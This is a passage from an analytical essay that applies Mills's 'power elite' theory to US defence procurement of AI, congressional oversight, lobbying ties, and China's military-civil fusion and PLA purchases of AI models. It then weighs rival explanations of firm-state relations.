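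The audits have had no visible effect on how much the Pentagon uses these agreements. Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software in 2025, after both inspector general reports. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He reasons that a slow purchase can leave soldiers without equipment they need, which may be worse than a wasted contract. That is a fair argument for buying quickly, but it does not explain why the department can't keep a complete list of its purchases.

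Auditors can only report and recommend, so they depend on people with more power to act on their findings. The Pentagon has failed eight financial audits in a row since 2018 and expects to pass its first in 2028.

### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

Congress could do far more than the auditors or the employees. It could ban autonomous weapons, forbid agencies from buying Americans' data, or refuse to pay for a programme. It sets most defence policy in the National Defense Authorization Act, a bill it passes every year. The House and Senate each write a version, and a small group of negotiators then agrees on the final text.

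The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, mostly gave the Pentagon more freedom in how it buys. It let purchasing officials manage related projects as a group and move money between them more easily, as technology companies had wanted. On AI, it created a steering committee to plan for more capable systems and barred the Pentagon from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither AI measure limited how the military could use American models.

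The final text left out a "right to repair" provision, which would have made manufacturers give the military the information it needs to fix its own equipment. Both chambers had included it in their bills. In its *Weekly Spotlight* (2025), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) blamed industry lobbyists for the removal. POGO had campaigned for the provision, so it is not a neutral source. The negotiators also dropped an alternative that POGO thought too generous to manufacturers, so they may simply have failed to agree. Either way, manufacturers kept the control over repairs that both chambers had voted to reduce.

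Congress was more combative over the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Many members were angry about the war with Iran and Hegseth's dismissals of senior officers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House bill is friendlier to industry, while the Senate committee's bill has more reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until those requirements are met.

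| Subject | Provision | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Rules on AI and autonomous weapons | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Buying AI | Measures on the purchase of AI and cloud services | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Ownership of suppliers | Wider disclosure of who owns defence contractors | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Pentagon shareholdings | Limits on buying stakes in private companies, with an oversight board | In the Senate committee's bill |
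| Repairs | A revised right to repair | In both bills |

Senator Warren supported the measures on AI purchases and contractors' owners, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. The limits on shareholdings address a newer kind of tie, in which the government owns part of a supplier. Because it gains when the supplier's shares rise, it has a reason to favour that company over its competitors. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that the committee also wanted regular briefings on such investments.

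None of this was law by mid-October. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. POGO reported in September that a motion to bring the Senate committee's bill to the floor had failed, 50 to 46. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing two separate versions on 15 October. Provisions found only in the Senate committee's bill are especially at risk of being dropped, because the House negotiators have no version of their own to defend. The White House has also objected that the House bill places "excessive reporting requirements" on its new battleship programme.

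### The Pentagon's request for looser lobbying rules

The Pentagon wanted Congress to use the same act to loosen section 1045, which limits lobbying by former senior Pentagon officials. Kapper (2026) reports in *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* that the proposal would abolish the one-year lobbying ban for one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents. The two-year ban for the most senior officials would stay, but it would no longer cover work behind the scenes.

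The second change would matter more to the AI firms. Under the proposal, someone in Dan Driscoll's position could plan a company's approach to the Army and write its arguments, as long as another employee delivered them. A firm would most want to hire a former Army Secretary for this kind of help.

The Pentagon argues that the current rules make it harder to recruit and keep good people, cut the government off from the expertise of those who leave, and conflict with the ethics laws for the rest of the executive branch. The recruitment argument is plausible, since someone with a career in industry may refuse a post that restricts their next job. But the Pentagon has filled many senior posts from industry under these rules, and former officials can already share their expertise without lobbying.

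A similar attempt in 2020 failed. In 2026 some members of Congress sought the opposite. In June a member submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) on disclosures by political appointees and by contractors who advise the government. Under it, a company with a pattern of disregarding the integrity rules could have lost its contracts.

### Ties between the committees and contractors

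The members of Congress who write the defence act have their own ties to the companies it affects. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026), a study for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, maps links between the House and Senate armed services committees and more than 100 defence contractors, consultants and lobbyists. It covers members who served on the committees between 2015 and 2025, and their top staff. According to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*, 21 former members and ten former senior staff went on to work for military contractors or as lobbyists.

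Several went to the newer technology companies. Mike Gallagher, a former member of the House committee, is an executive at Palantir, and Jeff Miller lobbies for the company. Christian Brose, once the Republican staff director of the Senate committee, is chief strategy officer at Anduril. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, lobbies for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. Vieson also sits on a commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy, including its use of unmanned boats.

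Current members have financial ties too. In December 2025 Representative Lisa McClain, who sits on the House committee, disclosed that her husband had bought between $100,000 and $250,000 of shares in xAI. Those shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged, a few months before SpaceX joined the Pentagon's agreements on classified networks. In 2026 seven members of the two committees broke the law on disclosing share trades, generally by reporting them late.

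The study records careers, not votes, so Mecklin claimed too much in calling it the most direct explanation yet of why the defence budget always rises. It does not compare the 31 with everyone who left the committees in those years, or test whether members who later joined contractors had supported those companies more than other members did. In other respects it probably understates the ties, because Mecklin left out campaign donations and the many people who left the Pentagon and other departments for the same companies.

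Donations from AI firms are rising quickly from a low level. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tracked nine AI-related firms and found that they and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The firms' spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade. The five biggest arms makers still spend far more, so the AI firms' money alone can't explain why Congress has set so few limits on military AI.

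### Which checks had an effect

Google's employees had the clearest success, ending one contract and keeping their company out of weapons work for years. The 2026 signers did not stop anything, though they may have helped improve OpenAI's terms. No one has identified a purchase that the audits changed. Congress did not pass any limit on how the military uses American AI models, but the lobbying limits that the Pentagon has tried to loosen since 2020 were still in force in mid-2026.

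This mostly fits what Mills wrote about the middle levels of power, but the three groups failed for different reasons. Employees and auditors lacked the power to decide how the military uses AI, while Congress has that power and did not use it. Mills would blame the local interests that divide its members, and ties to contractors may also help explain the inaction. A pluralist could answer that Congress's inaction shows consent rather than weakness, either because many members agree with the Pentagon or because voters have not yet made military AI a priority.

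The next Congress will test these explanations. Democrats will lead it from January 2027 (Williams, 2026, *Defense Business Brief*). They will need no Republican votes to demand the AI contracts or to call Hegseth and the companies' leaders to testify. Changing the law will be harder because Trump can veto bills, though presidents rarely want to veto the act that authorises the armed forces' pay.

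## China's AI firms, the army and the Party

In China, closer ties between civilian companies and the armed forces are declared state policy. China ought to be the clearest case of a power elite if the term means only that business, the military and the government work closely together. Mills, however, described leaders who share decisions, and the Chinese Communist Party can command companies in ways that no American president can.

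### Military-civil fusion

The Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party, draw on the technology, skills and money of the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy.

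Xi mainly wants civilian technology to reach the PLA faster and civilian companies to compete with the state arms makers, which have long been inefficient. In a collection of essays, *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Yoram Evron lists older weaknesses in the PLA's purchasing, including backward technology and poorly regulated ties between buyers and suppliers. Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

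The Party created a central commission for military-civil fusion in 2017, and Xi chairs it. He also leads the Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Below the central commission, provincial governments have their own fusion offices, and a state agency for the defence industry licenses arms producers.

Several laws limit a company's freedom to refuse work for the PLA, though none requires every software company to do it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or the security services ask for data. A 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property and direct companies to military production in a national emergency. The American government has a similar power under the Defense Production Act,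 which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. A Chinese company, however, has no independent court in which to contest such an order.

In ordinary times the PLA relies more on rewards. It offers subsidies and tax breaks to civilian companies that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that wins a public tender can also go on to receive contracts that the PLA awards by invitation, often with better margins than civilian sales.

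### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best public evidence on the PLA's suppliers comes from a study by McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024, used language models to extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that won at least twice.

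| Type of supplier | Number among the 338 | Contracts with a published price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors are companies that report no state ownership. They made up 72 per cent of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But they received only about a quarter of the money in contracts with a published price. State companies and research institutions with old ties to the military took 11 of the top 15 places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, the most successful state company, won 90.

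Private companies therefore do a lot of the PLA's AI work, but mostly in small pieces. They won 61 per cent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, while state companies won 63 per cent. This suggests real competition, though the notices list only the three strongest bidders, so many failed bids are missing. The study also leaves out secret contracts, which may well include the most important ones.

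"Nontraditional" vendors can still have ties to the state. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden counts as nontraditional, but its founder had been deputy director of a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. iFlytek Digital, the most successful private vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-translation system. Its former parent, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

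McFaul and colleagues do not attribute these results to military-civil fusion. China's technology industry grew quickly in the same years, and many young companies might have looked for military customers without any encouragement. The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, compared with a Chinese military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

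### DeepSeek, Qwen and the other leading models

The study ends just before January 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. In February Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. Reuters later found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

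By 2026 the PLA was asking for several companies' models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises procurement records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. One notice, from July, was a request for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber training range. Another was for servers for a command system that would use DeepSeek and Qwen. A third listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, which had to run on a military network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek.

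These records show what the PLA wants, but they give little evidence of whether the companies are helping. All four companies publish open models, so the PLA can run Qwen without asking Alibaba, much as Airbnb does. Chinese military researchers have also used models from companies that nobody would call partners of the PLA. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

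A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, beyond making its models available, and had supplied technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also said that procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. If the official is right about the services, DeepSeek is a military supplier, but the US government has not published its evidence.

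The House committees made a similar allegation about Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and the company, but could not say what the visitors discussed. The repeated visits are better evidence of a relationship than a tender that names a model, though they could also have been sales meetings. EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) adds that four of Zhipu's founders took part in research partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, links to China's Ministry of State Security. MI5's alert about the institute did not mention Zhipu or the research.

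The companies have mostly not commented. DeepSeek, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI, and Alibaba did not answer a question about the PLA's use of Qwen. But when the Pentagon added Alibaba to a list of companies that the Pentagon says support China's military, Alibaba denied being a military company or "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and sued for removal, as CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reports. Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, counted 188 companies on the list. In October a federal judge in California blocked a related ban on the Pentagon doing business with any firm that lobbied for Alibaba (Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026)). The judge left Alibaba on the list.

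The Chinese government defends the companies but doesn't discuss their military work. When Washington barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This objection is less convincing because Beijing also publicly urges civilian companies to serve the PLA. Alibaba's denial is harder to dismiss, since a company with large American shareholders has a lot to lose if it looks like an arms supplier.

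### How the Party keeps founders close

On 17 February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting in Beijing with leading private entrepreneurs. They included Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, whose robot dogs the PLA had already used in drills. A few guests spoke. Xi told the entrepreneurs that it was a good time for private companies to show their abilities, and urged them to love their country and share their wealth. Investors studied the guest list and the seating for signs of who was in favour. An invitation from Xi is valuable to a founder, but it does not give the founder a say in decisions.

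Some founders also hold seats in national political bodies. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, has served in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, joined the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. These seats give their holders prestige and a chance to propose policies, but neither body defies the Party leadership. The Party also controls who gets a seat. Pony Ma and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, were not among the members when new terms began in 2023.

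The Party also has a presence inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and company law requires businesses to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company it has no such formal power, and mainly promotes Party policy and checks that the company obeys the law. The state has sometimes bought more direct influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

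State funding also ties China's AI firms to the government. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, found that leading Chinese AI developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A 2025 Select Committee report alleged that Liang's companies had "significant" ties to government interests, including a state-linked research institute, according to Claims Journal (2025). Both reports come from politicians who want tougher restrictions on Chinese AI, but state funding of the industry is not in dispute.

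### What happened to Jack Ma

Jack Ma was probably China's best-known businessman when he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Ten days later, regulators stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Ma did not appear in public for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and Alibaba did not contest the fine. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

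The regulators had grounds for concern. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk, and Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites. American and European regulators have pursued technology companies over similar practices. But other founders learned from the timing of the first move, and from Ma's disappearance, that public criticism was dangerous. Ma's place in the front row in February 2025 showed that the Party could also forgive once it wanted private companies to invest again.

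The Party disciplines generals even more harshly. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

### Three partners or one hierarchy

Some of Mills's signs of a power elite are stronger in China than in the United States. One is that senior figures move between the arms industry and the government. The Politburo, the Party's top policy body, gained at least three such members in 2022: Zhang Guoqing, who had run Norinco, and Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun, both former executives of the aerospace company CASC. All three came from state-owned companies, where the Party had appointed them. No founder of a private technology company has ever sat on the Politburo or the Central Military Commission.

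The interests of the Party, the PLA and the AI companies overlap less than the policy implies. Companies want subsidies and protected customers, but they also want to sell abroad, and military work puts that at risk. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would serve the state at the companies' expense. (Washington briefly did the same to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.)

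There is little sign that AI firms, the army and the Party make decisions jointly. Xi chairs the bodies that set military and fusion policy, and founders attend when he invites them. Outsiders have even less influence. No Chinese court or legislature is known to have blocked a military AI project, and no Chinese company's staff have organised a public protest like the one at Google. Some objections may succeed in private.

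China looks much more like one hierarchy than like the elite Mills described, which required three groups that each had power of their own. The strongest evidence is that the Party can remove a general or ruin a company founder, and neither can do the same to the Party's leader.

Companies have more freedom in their daily work than the word "command" suggests. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the system "managed pluralism", in which the state provides the energy, data centres and trained people, and companies then compete. Local governments compete too, each backing its own favourites. The PLA advertises tenders and pays subsidies, which it would hardly need to do if companies simply obeyed. The Party sets the aims of the competition and can stop it at any time, but it depends on companies to invent things that officials could not have ordered.

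In the American cases, it is easy to confuse how close the ties are with who has power within them. The comparison with China helps to separate the two. Chinese founders have contracts, advisory seats and meetings with the president but very little say over the state, so such ties don't by themselves show partnership. A company's power is clearer from what happens when it refuses. Anthropic's treatment began much like Ant's, with a public disagreement followed within days by punishment on doubtful legal grounds. But Amodei went on criticising the government's terms, and a judge blocked most of the measures within a month. Alibaba has now fought the Pentagon in an American court, though it never took the regulators at home to court.

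## One elite, rival interests, state command or industry capture

Writers have explained the ties between AI firms and the American government in four ways. Some see a single elite of executives and officials, and others see competing companies that happen to deal with the same government. A third group expects the state to take control of the firms, and a fourth thinks the firms have already changed how the state buys. All four groups draw on much the same contracts and careers, but they expect different outcomes when a firm and the government disagree.

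| Explanation | Who sets policy | What should happen in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One elite | Leaders of the firms and the government, together | They settle it in private, and neither side suffers lasting harm |
| Rival interests | No stable group | Firms break ranks and gain from one another's trouble |
| State command | Officials | The firm gives way, or the government restricts or replaces it |
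| Industry capture | The firms, through rules that suit them | The government gives way |

### Chief executives at the G7 lunch

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7 held a working lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with the heads of the main American AI companies. The executives asked for an international forum to set standards for testing AI, and proposed that a coalition led by the United States write global rules. Axios reported that they were "seated and treated like heads of nation-states". Austin Sarat, a professor of jurisprudence and political science at Amherst College, draws on that report in The Fulcrum's *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (2026), where he argues that Mills's power elite acted openly at the lunch. He thinks only that openness would have surprised Mills.

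The lunch shows that the executives have high standing, but it is weak evidence of power. Sarat names no decision that came out of it. Five days earlier the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's two best models, and nine days later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sarat notes that no military leaders attended, so one of Mills's three hierarchies was missing. Sarat also misreads the White House's call for "coordinated action" on AI as a sign of collaboration with the companies, when the phrase refers to coordination among government departments. The administration's promise in the same period to "work closely with industry" is better evidence of such collaboration.

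The anthropologist Roberto González of San José State University argued in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, that large technology companies and venture capital firms are changing what the Pentagon buys and how it expects to fight. The five largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology companies between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion.

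A contract's ceiling can be a poor guide to the strength of a firm's tie to the military, though. In that period the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023 without producing an effective headset, and that Anduril took it over in 2025.

González's account also depends only on shared interests, not shared command, so it is closer to Eisenhower's military-industrial complex than to Mills's power elite. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, González compared the rise of defence technology to the California Gold Rush, in which people wanted the same thing but competed for it.

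### Competitors without an inner circle

In 2025, The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* argued that business, the military and the government no longer set the national agenda together. By this account, a group of moderate executives kept business leaders united in the 1950s and 1960s. They accepted unions, higher taxes and a limited welfare state in exchange for stability, and they restrained more reactionary businessmen. Foreign competition and new regulation in the 1970s weakened their commitment to this compromise. Wealthy conservatives outside the group then built their own think tanks and lobbies and outmanoeuvred the moderates. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision made it easier for individual billionaires to spend on politics on their own. The article also cites Chu and Davis's finding that the network of companies linked by shared directors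 has collapsed.

According to the magazine, the very rich have become more powerful since 1956, so its account isn't pluralist. But in its view they can no longer agree on a programme and hold one another to it. It describes the people now at the command posts as "a parade of Trump acolytes, opportunists, and those willing to look the other way".

The frontier firms' conduct in February 2026 fits this description well. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines, so a group like the old inner circle might have persuaded the firms to offer the Pentagon common terms. No group did, and the Pentagon got most of what it wanted from each company separately.

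Competing firms can still act together when their interests align. Six AI firms signed the September accord with Trump, and Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the cryptography findings. Some companies also profit from their rivals' success. Toh and Ayoub note that Anthropic reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and that the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for important parts of their technology. Competition among many firms may therefore still concentrate money and knowledge in a few companies.

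The New Republic also writes that many business leaders think Trump's tariffs are harmful but have supported him or been frightened into silence. If fear of the president keeps executives from opposing him, then the pressure comes from the state, and their rivalry explains only why they don't resist together.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much stronger state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a person can).

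Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI would soon take over AI research and quickly produce systems far more capable than people, which would decide wars. He thought that start-ups could not protect these systems from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave a decisive weapon to a chief executive. A government project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture that the firms entered more or less voluntarily, without outright nationalisation, and the main researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner also thought this would be safer than private control, because the government has a chain of command and constitutional checks, while a company's head may answer to almost nobody.

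Some of the forecast already looks accurate, though its deadline has not passed. In 2026 an intelligence agency began testing unreleased models, and officials gained a say over who could use them first. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 closely resembled the half-voluntary cooperation that Aschenbrenner described. The NSA also asked that only a small team continue the cryptography research because officials feared that China would steal the work, a concern in line with the essay's reasoning.

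The central prediction has not come true. The firms run the training of frontier models with private investors' money, and the government neither runs nor pays for it. The firms have not merged their research, and the Pentagon still buys from several of them. When the NSA asked for a pause, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced one.

Officials had power over the release and military use of models in 2026, but executives still decided what to build. State command explains Anthropic's treatment better than the other three explanations. It explains the cryptography episode less well, because the government needed knowledge that only the firms had. A crisis could still lead to the project that Aschenbrenner expected, and the export controls showed how quickly Washington can act when alarmed.

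### Sankar's demands and the buying rules of 2025

Critics say industry has captured a public body when that body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise or bargain with. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this has happened to the Pentagon's whole way of working. In a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Schwarz writes that the new defence culture prizes speed, risk and scale, as AI companies and their venture capital backers do. Schwarz calls this "a holistic shaping of the environment" in directions that make those investors rich. Toh and Ayoub similarly argue that the firms' influence goes beyond money, since the firms present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as its only possible suppliers.

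The best-known statement of what the industry wanted is "The Defense Reformation", which Palantir's Shyam Sankar published in October 2024. It consists of 18 theses, in imitation of Martin Luther. Sankar gave the essay to senators the following January (Sankar, 2025, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*).

Sankar complains mainly that the Pentagon is a monopsony, or sole buyer. It tells suppliers in detail what to make and often pays their costs plus a fee, so they gain nothing by working faster or more cheaply. Companies with other customers left the market, and the rest merged after a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon officials warned them of deep cuts. According to Sankar, companies that made little except weapons received 6 per cent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, and such companies now receive 86 per cent. Much of the rest used to go to companies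 like Chrysler, which made both cars and missiles.

Sankar wants to restore that earlier economy, the one Mills described, in which carmakers that also armed the country were at the centre of the power elite. Sankar could answer that a company with civilian customers depends less on generals, and Anthropic's willingness to lose its Pentagon work supports this.

Several of Sankar's demands became policy within about a year.

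| What Sankar asked for | What changed in 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Buy existing commercial products before developing new ones | Trump ordered a first preference for commercial solutions, and Hegseth adopted a "commercial-first" policy | Close |
| Use Other Transaction agreements more readily (from Senate testimony in 2023) | Hegseth made them a default way to buy software | Close |
| Stop fixing detailed requirements in advance | Hegseth abolished the system that set them for the armed forces jointly | Close |
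| Move money between projects in two months instead of two years | Congress let officials manage related projects as a group and shift funds more easily | Partial |
| Stop using cost-plus contracts for 95 per cent of purchases | No general ban | None |

The earliest of these changes came on 6 March 2025, 37 days after Sankar's testimony. In a one-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), Hegseth made Other Transaction agreements and Commercial Solutions Openings the default ways to buy qualifying software. Commercial Solutions Openings are pitching contests through which the Pentagon often awards Other Transaction agreements. Hegseth also forbade the armed services and defence agencies to add restrictions unless a law required it. Trump's order followed in April, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Modernizes Defense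 Acquisitions and Spurs Innovation* (2025) describes. Hegseth's wider overhaul also favoured buying outside the standard federal rules, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*.

### Whether the demands caused the rules

A close match between a demand and a rule doesn't prove that the demand caused the rule. Officials had wanted many of these changes for decades. A law that President Clinton signed in 1994 required the Pentagon to look for commercial products first. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld attacked the department's bureaucracy in a speech on 10 September 2001. Albon points out in *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* that the methods in the memo had existed for years. Toh and Ayoub cite government auditors' figures showing that spending through Other Transaction agreements had already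 grown tenfold between 2016 and 2024.

Officials also had their own reason. Stone reported for Reuters that one official told reporters the memo would let unconventional suppliers "play in the game" with the large contractors. People with no stake in Palantir can find Sankar's diagnosis convincing. *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover* (Shoebridge, 2024) calls it compelling but notes that Sankar "has a dog in the fight".

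Supporters of the capture theory can reply that the industry was also lobbying throughout those years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, praised the use of Other Transaction agreements to a House committee in 2018, then recommended them in 2019 as chair of a Pentagon advisory board. He also chaired a national commission on AI set up by Congress, and lawmakers wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI start-ups at the time. The commission is better evidence of influence than Sankar's essay because its proposals can be traced into law. But Congress had asked for the advice, and members of both parties voted for the proposals.

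Nobody has published drafts or correspondence showing that officials changed their minds after hearing from the industry or adopted its wording. A researcher would need such records to show that Sankar's essay changed the rules.

Lobbying figures have a similar weakness. The nine AI-related firms that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tracked raised their spending on defence lobbying about twelvefold in a decade, to $7.7 million a year, but all nine had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a winner. Without firms that lobbied and lost, the sample can't show whether lobbying helps. Some of the increase must also come from the industry being young, since Anthropic and xAI, which both won such awards, did not exist ten years ago. And a company with more government business has more reason to lobby, so the contracts may have led to the spending.

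The established arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX spent $11.7 million and $10.6 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2025, compared with $4.4 million for Palantir and $1.7 million for Anduril, according to Toh and Ayoub. Between 2020 and 2025, spending fell slightly at the two older companies, about doubled at Palantir and tripled at Anduril.

### Prices, profits and control

Pricing rules are some of the best evidence for the capture theory, because the public's loss is easier to see. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a supplier that faces too little competition must give the government certified cost figures. The law originally covered contracts above $100,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money. Congress has since raised the threshold to $10 million and exempted companies that do not usually work for the military, as well as products of a type sold commercially.

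Toh and Ayoub show how suppliers can exploit such gaps. TransDigm, which makes spare parts, avoided the requirement on 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after the engine became a "commercial item". The Pentagon has applied the same exemption to licences for Palantir's Maven software, although few civilian customers need a version that handles military secrets.

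The Pentagon answers that the paperwork slows contracts and that competition will control prices. The Pentagon is right that a small software company may struggle to document costs as an aircraft builder does. Toh and Ayoub reply that the law requires only figures a business would keep anyway, and that the government reimburses the cost of compliance. The argument about competition is also weak, because the law applies only when competition is already inadequate. Yet Congress widened the definition of a commercial item in the 1990s, before Palantir existed, so today's AI firms inherited this advantage.

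Traditional contractors still earn far more from defence than the newer companies do. Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal year 2025, while Palantir and Anduril each earned about $900 million. Most of the money spent through Other Transaction agreements has also gone to traditional contractors, which often qualify because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" supplier is so broad. Even if Silicon Valley rewrote the rules for its own benefit, its older rivals have so far benefited greatly from them. The balance could change, since Palantir's defence revenue grew by 54 per cent and Anduril's by 143 per cent in a typical year since 2016.

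Most of the evidence for capture concerns those two companies, not the firms that train frontier models. Anthropic's experience contradicts one of Sankar's theses. Sankar dismissed the fear that suppliers would switch off their products in wartime as a "tired excuse" for excluding commercial companies, arguing that a contract can guarantee continued service. In 2026 the Pentagon used that fear to justify excluding Anthropic. Capture explains why the Pentagon moved towards the industry's position on procurement within about a year, but not why most of the frontier firms moved towards the Pentagon's position on who controls the products it has bought over the same period.

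### The case for close ties

Supporters of close ties between technology firms and the state think the country needs more such ties. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue for them in *The Technological Republic* (2025). In a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they criticise a generation of founders who spoke of grand purposes "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces". They argue that free societies can't survive on moral appeal alone and must be able to deter attack, which will increasingly require weapons that depend on software. They also think those societies' enemies will build such weapons whether or not American engineers agree to.

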